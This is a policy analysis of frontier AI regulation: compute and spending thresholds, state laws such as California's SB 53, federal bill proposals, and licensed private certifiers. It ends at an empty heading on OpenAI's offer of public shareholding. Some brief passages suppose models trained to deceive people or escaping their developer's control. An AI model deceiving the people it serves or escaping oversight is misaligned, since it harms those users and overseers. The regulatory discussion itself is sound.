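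The bill used the amount of computing in training as a stand-in for how dangerous a model might be, and this measure started to fail almost immediately. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by spending more time on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's computing threshold. The cost threshold became outdated too. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

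Training computation is also hard to count. Developers restart failed runs, and they use existing models to write training data for new ones. A legislature would have to decide whether to count the computation used for either. Two states could decide differently, so a model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. A developer could also arrange its training to stay just under the threshold.

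Regulating how AI is used avoids these calculations but applies to far more people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected a person's access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar opportunities. It defined a decision so broadly that a business advertising a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The bill exempted small businesses as users, but larger companies would have had to answer technical questions about a model that are difficult even for specialists.

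Rules on use also come too late for some dangers. If training gives a model a tendency to deceive people, a hospital or bank that uses the model has little chance of noticing, and may itself be deceived. Rules on use still make sense for a narrow purpose such as approving loans, where the harm is well understood and the lender controls the decision.

### The case for entity-based regulation

Ball and Ramakrishnan make an exploratory case for regulating large developers as companies in a July 2025 paper, written before Ball joined the White House staff. Under their sample wording, the law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Legislators could choose a different figure or count only spending on computing.

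A spending threshold has practical advantages. Companies already keep accounts, and legislators understand accounts better than they understand training methods. A high threshold exempts startups and lets a small agency concentrate on a handful of firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the leading companies to change more slowly than their models, so the law would need revising less often.

Their main analogy compares banks with drug companies. A drug takes years to develop, and the manufacturer's later actions don't normally make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. Regulators can therefore approve drugs one at a time. A bank provides services continuously, and a failure in its internal controls can make a safe account risky overnight. American law therefore regulates many financial firms as institutions, with requirements that depend on characteristics such as size.

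A frontier developer resembles the bank in this respect. It updates its models and safeguards after release, and hundreds of millions of people may depend on the same system. Its security matters as much as its products. A foreign government that stole a powerful training method could build its own model, even if the developer's existing models had not changed. A dishonest employee could sabotage the tests for dangerous behavior. A rule about models would not cover either event, but a rule about companies could require the developer to vet staff and protect its methods.

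Company-wide rules also avoid the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. The question arises under the EU AI Act because the Act regulates models. Winter and Bullock note that it is often unclear whether a change creates a new model and so triggers the duties that apply to one, and the European AI Office calls this a difficult question with large economic consequences. Under an entity-based law, a developer might instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in all its systems. It would report sooner if it made a decision likely to increase the danger substantially, whether or not it called the result a new model.

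The proposal specifies whom to regulate but not how strictly. At the light end, covered companies would have to disclose their riskiest activities. A stronger version might require them to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or to hire independent auditors before making dangerous decisions. At the strict end, Ball and Ramakrishnan mention nuclear power regulation, with its operating licenses and continuous inspection. They do not choose among these options and suspect they would disagree with each other about which is best.

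### Objections to a company-based trigger

A developer might split its research among subsidiaries so that each spent less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in bankruptcy and banking law. Because there are so few frontier developers, an attempt to hide one would also be obvious. This reply is convincing, and California already counts affiliates' revenue when it decides which developers are large.

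They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to companies far below the threshold. They concede that entity-based regulation would then not be enough by itself, and they have no good answer to how governments should regulate everyone else. Strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. They suggest investing heavily in defenses for critical infrastructure. They also argue that the most advanced companies would still need special rules, because new dangers are likely to appear at those companies first.

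The spread of dangerous abilities was once mainly a worry about the future. By October 2026, Z.ai's open-weight model was only six or seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. A company-based law could require OpenAI to protect its most capable model, but intruders could soon download something similar from a developer the law did not reach. Hospitals and power companies can use the months in between to repair their systems, but the delay is too short for company-based rules to replace investment in defenses.

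Spending thresholds also become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing costs were less than half the sample $1 billion threshold in 2023 and nearly ten times the threshold in a single quarter of 2026. That threshold could have missed an important developer in 2023 and might soon cover companies far behind the frontier. Legislators would have to revise it, but they could do so from published accounts without following each change in how models are trained.

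Bank regulation is a good guide to what to inspect at an AI developer, but a weaker guide to how to inspect it. Bank examiners know what to look for because banks have failed many times and regulators have studied why. An AI examiner could check whether a developer had followed its own security plan, but would find it much harder to judge whether the plan was good enough.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a compromise in which training a large model brings a company under the law, but the duties then cover all of the company's conduct. California adopted something close to this in SB 53, whose computing threshold and revenue test trigger duties that include reporting on the risks of internal use.

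### The laws already in force

After the defeat of SB 1047, state legislators emphasized transparency more and liability less, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on safety frameworks, disclosure and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table shows where California, New York and the EU stood in early December 2026.

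| Law | Dates | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework; developers publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
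| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2, 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026 | All developers document their models; those with the most capable models also assess and reduce severe risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws require companies to publish documents much like those that leading developers were already producing voluntarily, but a developer in California can now face a penalty for failing to follow its published framework. The weakness is that developers write their own frameworks, so a company that promises little can comply more easily than one that promises more.

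SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law also protects employees who report such risks, but Winter and Bullock note that this protection covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address them. An engineer who came across a danger while doing other work would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, so it might not protect the engineer, because releasing a dangerous model may not be illegal.

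European rules require more detail. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, calls for a safety framework and a separate report on how each model meets it. A regulator sees material that the public does not, so a developer can disclose more without revealing trade secrets. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which California and New York cannot do under their frontier laws.

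New York is setting up its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, so the office's staff will work alongside people who know how to examine a company. In California, much depends on how officials apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report on the first year after the law passed, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

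The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using existing law, which has let it act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries since 1938. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

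This FTC power suits cases where a developer advertises a safeguard that does not work. It is less suited to cases where a developer openly releases a dangerous model, because the people at risk may never have bought anything from the company or read its claims. The FTC also generally investigates after the event.

### Four proposals for a federal law

Congress began the summer much more willing to override state laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, proposed that federal law preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It also differed from the state laws in what it covered. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less. But the draft did not require a catastrophe to come from a single incident, and it counted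 some incidents as critical before anyone had been harmed.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework so far but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law. According to Policy Gradients, when the sponsors turned it into the first FRONTIER Act in July, they narrowed the preemption to cover only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. A Senate draft in September included a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models, and another attempt to override state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

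By December the leading bills had dropped preemption of stronger state laws. The table compares them with a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico obtained and published in October.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who can block a release | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Stronger state laws remain |
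| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The new regulator, whose approval a developer needs before release | Stronger state laws remain |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators placed inside companies | The commerce secretary | Stronger state laws remain |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay | The government, if it shows a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Federal law overrides some state laws |

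The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, as Hashim and colleagues point out. This gives the regulator room to learn, but developers could find it hard to predict what would lead to a block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act reverses the default by requiring approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing. A statute would at least require a signed decision, which OpenAI did not get when it delayed GPT-5.6.

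Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before a developer used them internally, as well as before it sold them. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability and require human oversight of the developer's research, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. No other federal bill regulates such early stages of development. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders.

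Most of these measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published only an outline by November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and released the text on December 2. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce all these bills. Even if Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the main safety requirements would not take effect until the second half of 2028.

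Anthropic's draft bill would set the highest threshold for government action. Officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. A developer could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on what they found.

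Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the first FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The criticism has merit, because a model that helps intruders may contribute to many attacks that each cause less than $1 billion in damage, and nobody can predict when the largest will come. The draft also looks weaker than the framework Anthropic published in June, under which the government could block or reverse releases that failed a test, as in aviation. Anthropic says the draft contains the same proposals.

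Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved. Two days after it published that framework, a letter forced it to take two models offline without a hearing. A court could protect a developer from a repeat of this while applying a lower threshold than the one Anthropic chose. After the criticism, Anthropic told The Next Web in October that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording.

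### An evaluation that cannot stop a release

OpenAI took a different position on release in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal framework published on June 2. The blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise to carry one out. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block the model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

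OpenAI also wants annual independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and liability for developers that cause severe harms, with no blanket exemption for those that comply with the rules. It calls the overall approach "reverse federalism," meaning that Congress should now adopt nationally the rules that states tried first and preempt state laws on the same risks.

In a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan goes through this blueprint provision by provision. The critique predates Anthropic's leaked draft by four months. Khan mainly objects that a mandatory evaluation becomes close to advisory if the evaluator cannot withhold permission. The developer would still face bad publicity and possible lawsuits, but neither can reverse a biological attack. The deadline makes this worse, because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan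 suggests that a missed deadline could instead lead to a limited extension. Khan also acknowledges that OpenAI's design has a real benefit, since no single government censor would control what a company can offer its customers.

Publishing the findings might have more effect than this criticism suggests. In the disputes over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, outsiders never saw the government's evaluations. If CAISI had publicly called a model's safeguards inadequate and the developer released it anyway, the developer would have trouble selling it to banks and hospitals, and anyone who later sued would have a strong argument. Publication would work best for dangers that customers care about. It would do much less to deter a developer that expected to gain a decisive lead by ignoring the warning.

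The order in which Congress acted would also matter, because it can override state laws in a day, while building up CAISI and training qualified auditors would take years. Khan warns that if preemption came first, the country could lose working state laws before the federal system was ready. The shortage of qualified people also affects the choice between private and government evaluators. Private assessors are useful when there are too many products for officials to test, but with about five frontier developers, government staff might be quicker to organize and more independent. This supports the approach of the SAFE AI Act, although the government would have to compete with the developers for the same experts.

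Developers could influence the rules even if the evaluator is a government body. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measures of recursive self-improvement with frontier developers, using data the developers supply. Khan accepts that industry has to take part because it has most of the expertise, but wants the methods to be published and validated by others, with the public body making the final decision. Otherwise, the public body could end up applying the companies' own idea of what is dangerous, even under a neutral law.

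### Building capacity before heavy rules

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock published their essay *Radical Optionality* on April 20, 2026. They think governments should avoid strict rules for the time being and prepare to regulate well if strict rules become necessary. Their argument starts from four assumptions:

- AI could transform society within ten years, on the scale of the industrial revolution.
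- Nobody knows what its abilities, benefits and dangers will be.
- A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the institutions that could provide it.

If all four are true, a government that acts now may write the wrong rules, and one that waits until the danger is obvious will not have the staff to enforce the right ones. As an example of the first risk, Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete soon after it passed. Laws are also hard to undo, and Congress enacted only 27 in 2023.

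Under this model, the government would spend heavily on its capacity to oversee developers. Developers would report to government about their most capable models, publish their safety policies, and eventually undergo audits. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a permanent legal basis and more money, extend whistleblower protections, and let agencies hire experts quickly, perhaps with a reserve corps to call on in an emergency. The government would help developers guard against theft. An agency would define which models count as frontier, since it could update the definition faster than a legislature.

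The idea is "radical" because of how much money, effort and political capital Winter and Bullock would spend. They argue that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless is worth pursuing if it might improve a transition of this size. This reasoning works better for money than for effort or political capital. A Congress that passes few laws may have to choose between funding an agency and giving it real powers.

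One objection is that a government with more power to regulate will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their measures give the government information and staff rather than authority to issue orders, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies. They deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list, and they cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning about abuse.

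The charge of delay is harder to answer. Less than two months after the essay appeared, the government decided that Fable 5 was dangerous enough to restrict. By September, OpenAI had a model that reached the top level of the company's own scale for hacking ability. Critics can reasonably say that the time for preparation was already over. Winter and Bullock accept in principle that preparation stops being enough once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they do not specify who would decide that this point had come, or on what evidence.

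Events since April support their diagnosis better than their timetable. They predicted that an unprepared government might act suddenly and badly, and the June order, which had a doubtful legal basis and was issued without a hearing, is a fair example. But officials did not build the capacity to do better, and in November CAISI still had a $10 million budget and no permanent head. Postponing strict rules preserves a government's options only if it uses the time to prepare, which the United States has mostly not done so far.

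By July, Bullock wanted Congress to pass a federal framework if the broad preemption was removed. This is consistent with the essay, which opposes preempting state laws before Congress has decided what will replace them, and it suggests that preparation and legislation can proceed together. Winter and Bullock mention conditional rules, which Congress could pass now but which would take effect only after a specified event. For example, a duty to delay release might begin once a model could break into well-defended networks without help. Such a rule would answer much of the criticism about delay, provided evaluators could agree on when a model had reached that capability.

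### The disputed release under general rules

In the disputed-release case, SB 53 would require the developer to publish its framework and a report on the model. The developer could then launch the model despite the security agency's fears for hospitals and power companies. If the developer had followed its own framework honestly, California could not use SB 53 to stop the launch.

OpenAI's blueprint would add a CAISI evaluation. The evaluators could repeat the agency's demonstration and publish a warning, probably without the intercepted messages. The warning would help a hospital decide what to repair first, but the developer could still go ahead. If the evaluators were too busy to finish in time, the developer could go ahead before they had published a warning.

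The MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market until the regulator approved it, which would give the regulator time to decide but little reason to hurry. The developer would bear the cost of a delay, and people would blame the regulator more for an attack than for a delay. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators already inside the company might have found the weakness months earlier, before the launch date was set. The commerce secretary could also block the release. But if the secretary relied on the secret messages, the developer would need a way to challenge evidence it could not see.

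Anthropic's draft would send the dispute to court. A judge could read the messages in private, as federal judges do in some national security cases. The judge could then give the developer a summary that protected the agency's source. This is the fairest of these procedures to the developer, but the agency would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Messages in which hackers discussed the model might not be enough, and an attack that shut down one regional hospital network would probably fall short of $1 billion.

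If the model went on sale and an intruder used it, the hospitals would want compensation. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers unintended actions by a model, but in this case the model would have done what its user intended. The hospitals might instead have to sue for negligence, and the developer would reply that it had tested the safeguards and found only minor gaps.

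## Oversight by licensed private bodies

A government without enough inspectors could license private organizations to examine frontier developers. They could pay private-sector salaries and revise their tests without waiting for a legislature. But they would usually depend on the companies they judge for income, so their reliability would depend heavily on how closely the government supervises them.

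### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to defraud thousands of people. The victims can't find the criminal, so they sue the developer for negligence, and a jury decides whether it took reasonable care. Dean Ball's plan of April 2025 would let developers avoid that kind of lawsuit by accepting private oversight. As Ball (2025) explains in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, it would work as follows:

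1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private certifiers that have the necessary expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each certifier publishes its own safety and security standards.
3. A developer chooses a certifier, or stays out of the scheme and takes its chances in court.
4. The certifier checks that the developer meets its standards, and audits it once a year.
5. As long as the developer remains certified, nobody can sue it in tort (the law of wrongful injury) for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
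6. The commission periodically audits the certifiers and decides whether to renew their licenses.

A developer that stops meeting the standards can lose its certification and the legal protection that comes with it. The protection also doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a certifier is negligent, for example by ignoring violations, the commission can revoke its license, and every developer it certified then loses protection. A careful developer could therefore lose protection because a competitor with the same certifier caused a disaster. Ball intends this risk to give developers a reason to avoid certifiers with a reputation for leniency.

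The protection covers only misuse by others. If a model escaped from its developer's test environment and began defrauding people, the victims could still sue. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply.

Ball prefers several certifiers to one government regulator partly because of lobbying. Lawyers or doctors threatened by AI might press a central regulator to require licensed professionals to review a model's work, but a certifier that added needless requirements would lose clients to competitors. Ball also doubts that Congress would fund a public regulator properly, and expects private bodies to be quicker to use AI in their inspections.

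The argument against relying on lawsuits is that judges and juries with no special knowledge would write the first safety standards, in whatever order cases arrived. Ball points out that fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the criminal used. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an AI developer, unlike a phone company, trains its product to refuse dangerous requests and can do this well or badly.

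### Outcomes and methods

Ball's plan draws substantially on "regulatory markets," an idea proposed by Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In Hadfield's (2026) version, presented in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, joining is compulsory, and developers would face penalties if they failed to sign up with a licensed certifier or stay in good standing with it. The government would also decide what certifiers have to achieve, whereas Ball mostly leaves that to the certifiers.

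A government can regulate methods or outcomes. A Chinese draft standard from 2024 regulates methods by requiring a model to give the "correct" answer to a set percentage of questions from a standard list. This is easy to check, but a developer can train a model to pass without making it much safer. A rule about outcomes might prohibit models that make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than it already is with other tools. The company usually works out how to comply with such a rule, but in a regulatory market the certifier designs the tests and decides which safeguards its clients need. The government then judges the certifier by whether its clients achieve the outcome.

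Hadfield believes that licensing private certifiers would solve two problems. The first is that AI companies now largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The government would make that decision instead. The second is that the science of testing AI models is not yet settled. Certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to invest in it.

The approach suits harms that are common enough to count. A regulator can compare the accident rate of self-driving cars with that of human drivers and see which certifiers are doing a good job. It cannot judge certifiers this way on biological weapons, because even one failure would be unacceptable. It would have to judge them by the quality of their tests, which would take much of the expertise it was relying on them to provide. Hadfield acknowledges that the government would need technical staff but expects the job to be easier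 than regulating developers directly, which seems optimistic for rare catastrophes.

### Registering models and agents

Hadfield also proposes a national register of frontier models, which a government could create without settling any of these arguments. Before deploying an advanced model in the country, a developer would report the model's size, how much computing power and data it had used, where the data came from, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test, and the government would keep the information confidential. If one developer reported a dangerous ability, officials could find out whether its competitors had tested for it.

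Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new recruit is allowed to work. Officials could therefore use the register as an "off-switch" by suspending a model's registration, which would require its customers to stop using it. This might require an automatic check every time a customer's software contacted the model. Unlike the export order against Fable 5, a suspension would be based on a law written for the purpose. But Hadfield does not describe a right of appeal, and without one a developer would be no better protected than Anthropic was in June.

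A second register would cover AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. If an agent orders goods and never pays, the supplier cannot sue until it knows who is responsible for the agent. A register could link each agent to a person or company, as company registers already give a name and address for legal papers. Hadfield thinks agents may eventually need to own assets and be sued in their own right, as corporations can.

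### Lessons from other industries

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) examines how well oversight has worked elsewhere. It focuses on protecting models against theft, misuse and sabotage, a narrower question than whether to release them. It draws on interviews with 17 people and lists eight American security regimes, which cover chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear reactors, classified information, defense contractors' data, government cloud services, health records and payment cards.

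They identify four elements that a regime needs. Their cases show what happens when each is weak:

- **Leadership and institutional capacity.** The number of federal investigators for health-data rules fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60, while complaints rose substantially.
- **Security requirements.** Standards that the electricity industry wrote for itself left out some recognized good practice on cybersecurity. Government standards had problems too, since officials did not update their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade.
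- **Verification.** The Pentagon used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections, and many contractors now need an independent assessment.
- **Enforcement.** Some electricity companies ignored reliability standards while these were voluntary. In 2005 Congress gave the industry's own standards body the power to penalize them.

The payment card industry is the closest of these to Ball's plan because a private council sets its rules. Researchers tested the scanning tools used in certification and found that some missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses had received certificates. Even an independent certifier therefore needs someone to check its methods.

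Mitch and colleagues then outline four models for AI and estimate how each would perform:

| Model | How it works | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress makes standards compulsory for high-risk developers, and officials inspect them | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government must meet its standards | Medium | Medium | Medium |
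| Industry consortium | Developers agree on standards, and outside auditors check them | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Enhanced self-regulation | Developers choose their own practices, with government intelligence and technical help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are informed judgments, because Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to establish which existing regime had produced the best security. Still, the table helps to explain Ball's offer of legal protection. The main weakness of a voluntary consortium is that developers have little reason to join, and protection from lawsuits would give them one.

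### Why a certifier might be lenient

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentives could work. Two certifiers compete for five developers, and a certifier earns $5 million a year in profit from each client. One applies demanding tests and has a single client. It could win the other four by relaxing its tests, which would raise its profit by $20 million a year. If it lost its license, it would lose future business worth $150 million.

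Easier tests would save each developer $50 million a year, mostly through earlier releases. But if the certifier lost its license, each developer would lose its legal protection, at an average cost of $400 million. The results depend on how likely the commission is to withdraw the license of a lenient certifier in any year:

| Chance of withdrawal | Certifier's gain from leniency | Certifier's expected loss | Developer's saving | Developer's expected loss |
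|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $20 million | $3 million | $50 million | $8 million |
| 10 percent | $20 million | $15 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| 20 percent | $20 million | $30 million | $50 million | $80 million |

A commission that waits for a public disaster might withdraw a lenient certifier's license only 2 percent of the time, so leniency benefits everyone except the public. Leniency stops benefiting the certifier and the developer once the chance of withdrawal reaches about 13 percent. Regular audits would exceed that threshold if they caught a lenient certifier one year in five and always led to withdrawal.

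In the middle row, the audits are just as good but the commission acts on only half of what it finds, and leniency becomes profitable again. The commission would have good reason to hesitate, because if all five developers had moved to the lenient certifier, withdrawing its license would expose the whole American frontier industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls withdrawal a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to save it for serious misconduct, but certifiers could take advantage of that restraint.

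Smaller penalties, such as fines or a repeat audit at the certifier's expense, would be easier to use. The government could also assign certifiers to developers, which would remove most of the reward for leniency but also the competition that Ball and Hadfield rely on.

### Objections and replies

Hadfield responds to the fear of capture by arguing that private certifiers have more to lose than public regulators. An agency that is lenient with an industry usually survives, while a certifier caught doing so loses all its business. This deterrent depends on the government being willing to withdraw licenses, and an industry that has captured the certifiers may be able to influence the commission too. Ball suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry.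 These limits are sensible, but they would make it harder to hire people who understand the models.

The small number of developers is a more awkward problem. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names only four companies that one federal draft would require to undergo audits: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. With so few clients, a certifier would have a strong incentive not to offend any of them. Ball expects certifiers to specialize in areas such as robotics or open-weight models, which might keep more of them in business. But this would add little competition to examine the four largest developers, because a robotics specialist could not easily take over that work.

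Certifiers would also need access to confidential information. Hadfield notes that outside testers can see a model's answers, but not how often users ask dangerous questions or which filters are running. A law can require developers to open their records, but this helps only if they have kept them. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late if no records were made at the time. The government's classified evidence is harder to obtain, and Ball's plan has no procedure for it. Certifiers could seek security clearances, as many defense contractors do, but they would then depend on the goodwill of the agencies that grant them.

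The last objection is that Ball's plan gives developers legal protection in return for too little. A developer could be careless, but not grossly careless, and owe nothing to the people its model helped to harm. Ball is open to ending the protection above a certain level of damage, such as $500 million. Another possibility is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

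Ball also notes that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal compensation program for vaccine injuries. This is a good argument for a compensation fund, but the plan does not include one. Without a fund, a rebuttable presumption looks fairer than full protection, since victims would at least have a chance of being paid.

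### What legislatures have adopted

Several states have taken up parts of Ball's proposal, but none of the laws described here gives developers protection from lawsuits in return for private certification, the proposal's central exchange. California came closest with an early version of SB 813, which would have given certified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The legislature dropped that provision before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026.

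Under the final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to work out how it will approve "independent verification organizations." These organizations may charge developers market rates, but their fees may not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a jury may consider it and still find the developer negligent. BSA, a software industry group, objected that a state framework was premature. According to CIO Dive, on the same day that Newsom signed SB 813, he also signed a companion bill that creates a state register of AI auditors.

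Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the state's safety law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must have suitable experience and access to all the material it needs, and that the developer must keep the full report for five years after it stops deploying the model. Ball would have encouraged outside oversight with a reward instead of requiring it.

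ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* explains that Connecticut will run a pilot program with up to five approved organizations starting in July 2027. Virginia has only ordered a study. Connecticut's law also has a separate safe harbor for businesses that use AI, which Holland & Knight (2026) describe as a presumption that an approved business complies with consumer protection and privacy laws. A state department, not a private certifier, grants that approval.

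In Congress, the Great American AI Act draft and the first FRONTIER Act proposed licensed private verifiers, but neither has become law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act draft would have protected verifiers from lawsuits over models they had audited, but left developers open to product liability claims. This is less generous to developers than Ball's proposal, but it removes one reason for verifiers to be careful.

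### The disputed release with a private certifier

In the disputed-release case, the security agency would take its concerns about the hospitals and power companies to the developer's certifier. The certifier could repeat the demonstration within days and threaten to withdraw certification unless the developer fixed the problem. Under Ball's plan, the developer could still release the model and accept the risk of lawsuits. The commission could not block the release either, because it has power only over the certifiers.

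The intercepted messages would help only if some of the certifier's staff had security clearances. Those staff would then have to put pressure on a paying client without telling it why. The developer could look for another certifier, whose staff might not have seen the messages and might agree that the gaps in the safeguards were minor.

If the model went on sale and an intruder used it against a hospital, full legal protection would normally prevent the hospital from suing the developer. The agency's warning could change that, because a court might consider it reckless to launch the model despite the warning. The developer would reply that it had seen only part of the evidence, and the court might need the secret messages to decide who was right.

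Hadfield's register would give the agency faster results. Officials could suspend the model's registration as soon as the developer filed it, which would bar business customers from using the model. If the fears proved groundless, the developer would bear the cost of the delay, unless the legislature had provided for an appeal or compensation.

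## Public shareholding in AI companies

Public shareholding, unlike licenses, audits and contracts, would change who owns an AI developer. The new shareholder would be either the government itself or a public wealth fund, which holds shares on behalf of citizens. In 2026 OpenAI discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half of every large AI company. Both plans would give the public a financial interest in AI, but only Sanders's plan is intended to give the public a say in what the companies do.

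### Income and votes

A share can carry a right to income, a right to vote, or both. Income comes from dividends, which a company pays out of its profits, or from selling the share at a higher price. Votes let the holder help choose directors and approve major changes such as mergers. Anthropic already separates the two rights. Amazon and Google hold shares that carry income but almost no votes, while the co-founders' Class F share carries votes but no income.

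A public shareholding that provides only income has little direct effect on what a developer builds. If a public fund received 5 percent of a developer's dividends and had no vote, the same executives would still decide what to research and which models to release. The indirect effects could be larger. Dividends use money that the developer might have spent on training, and officials may hesitate to restrict a company when voters share in its profits.

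Shareholder votes can change a developer's direction, but slowly. Shareholders elect directors rather than vote on model releases. The directors appoint a chief executive, who decides on releases or delegates the decision. A fund with enough votes could replace directors who neglected safety, but it would have little influence over a launch two weeks away unless its own directors were already on the board. A small voting stake in OpenAI would give a fund even less influence, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board.

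A government that mainly wants a veto can ask for a "golden share," a single share with special powers over certain decisions, rather than half of the company. The Trump administration already has stakes in roughly 20 private companies, some of them golden shares, according to a Cato Institute estimate that Lichtenberg (2026) cites in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*.

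### OpenAI's offer

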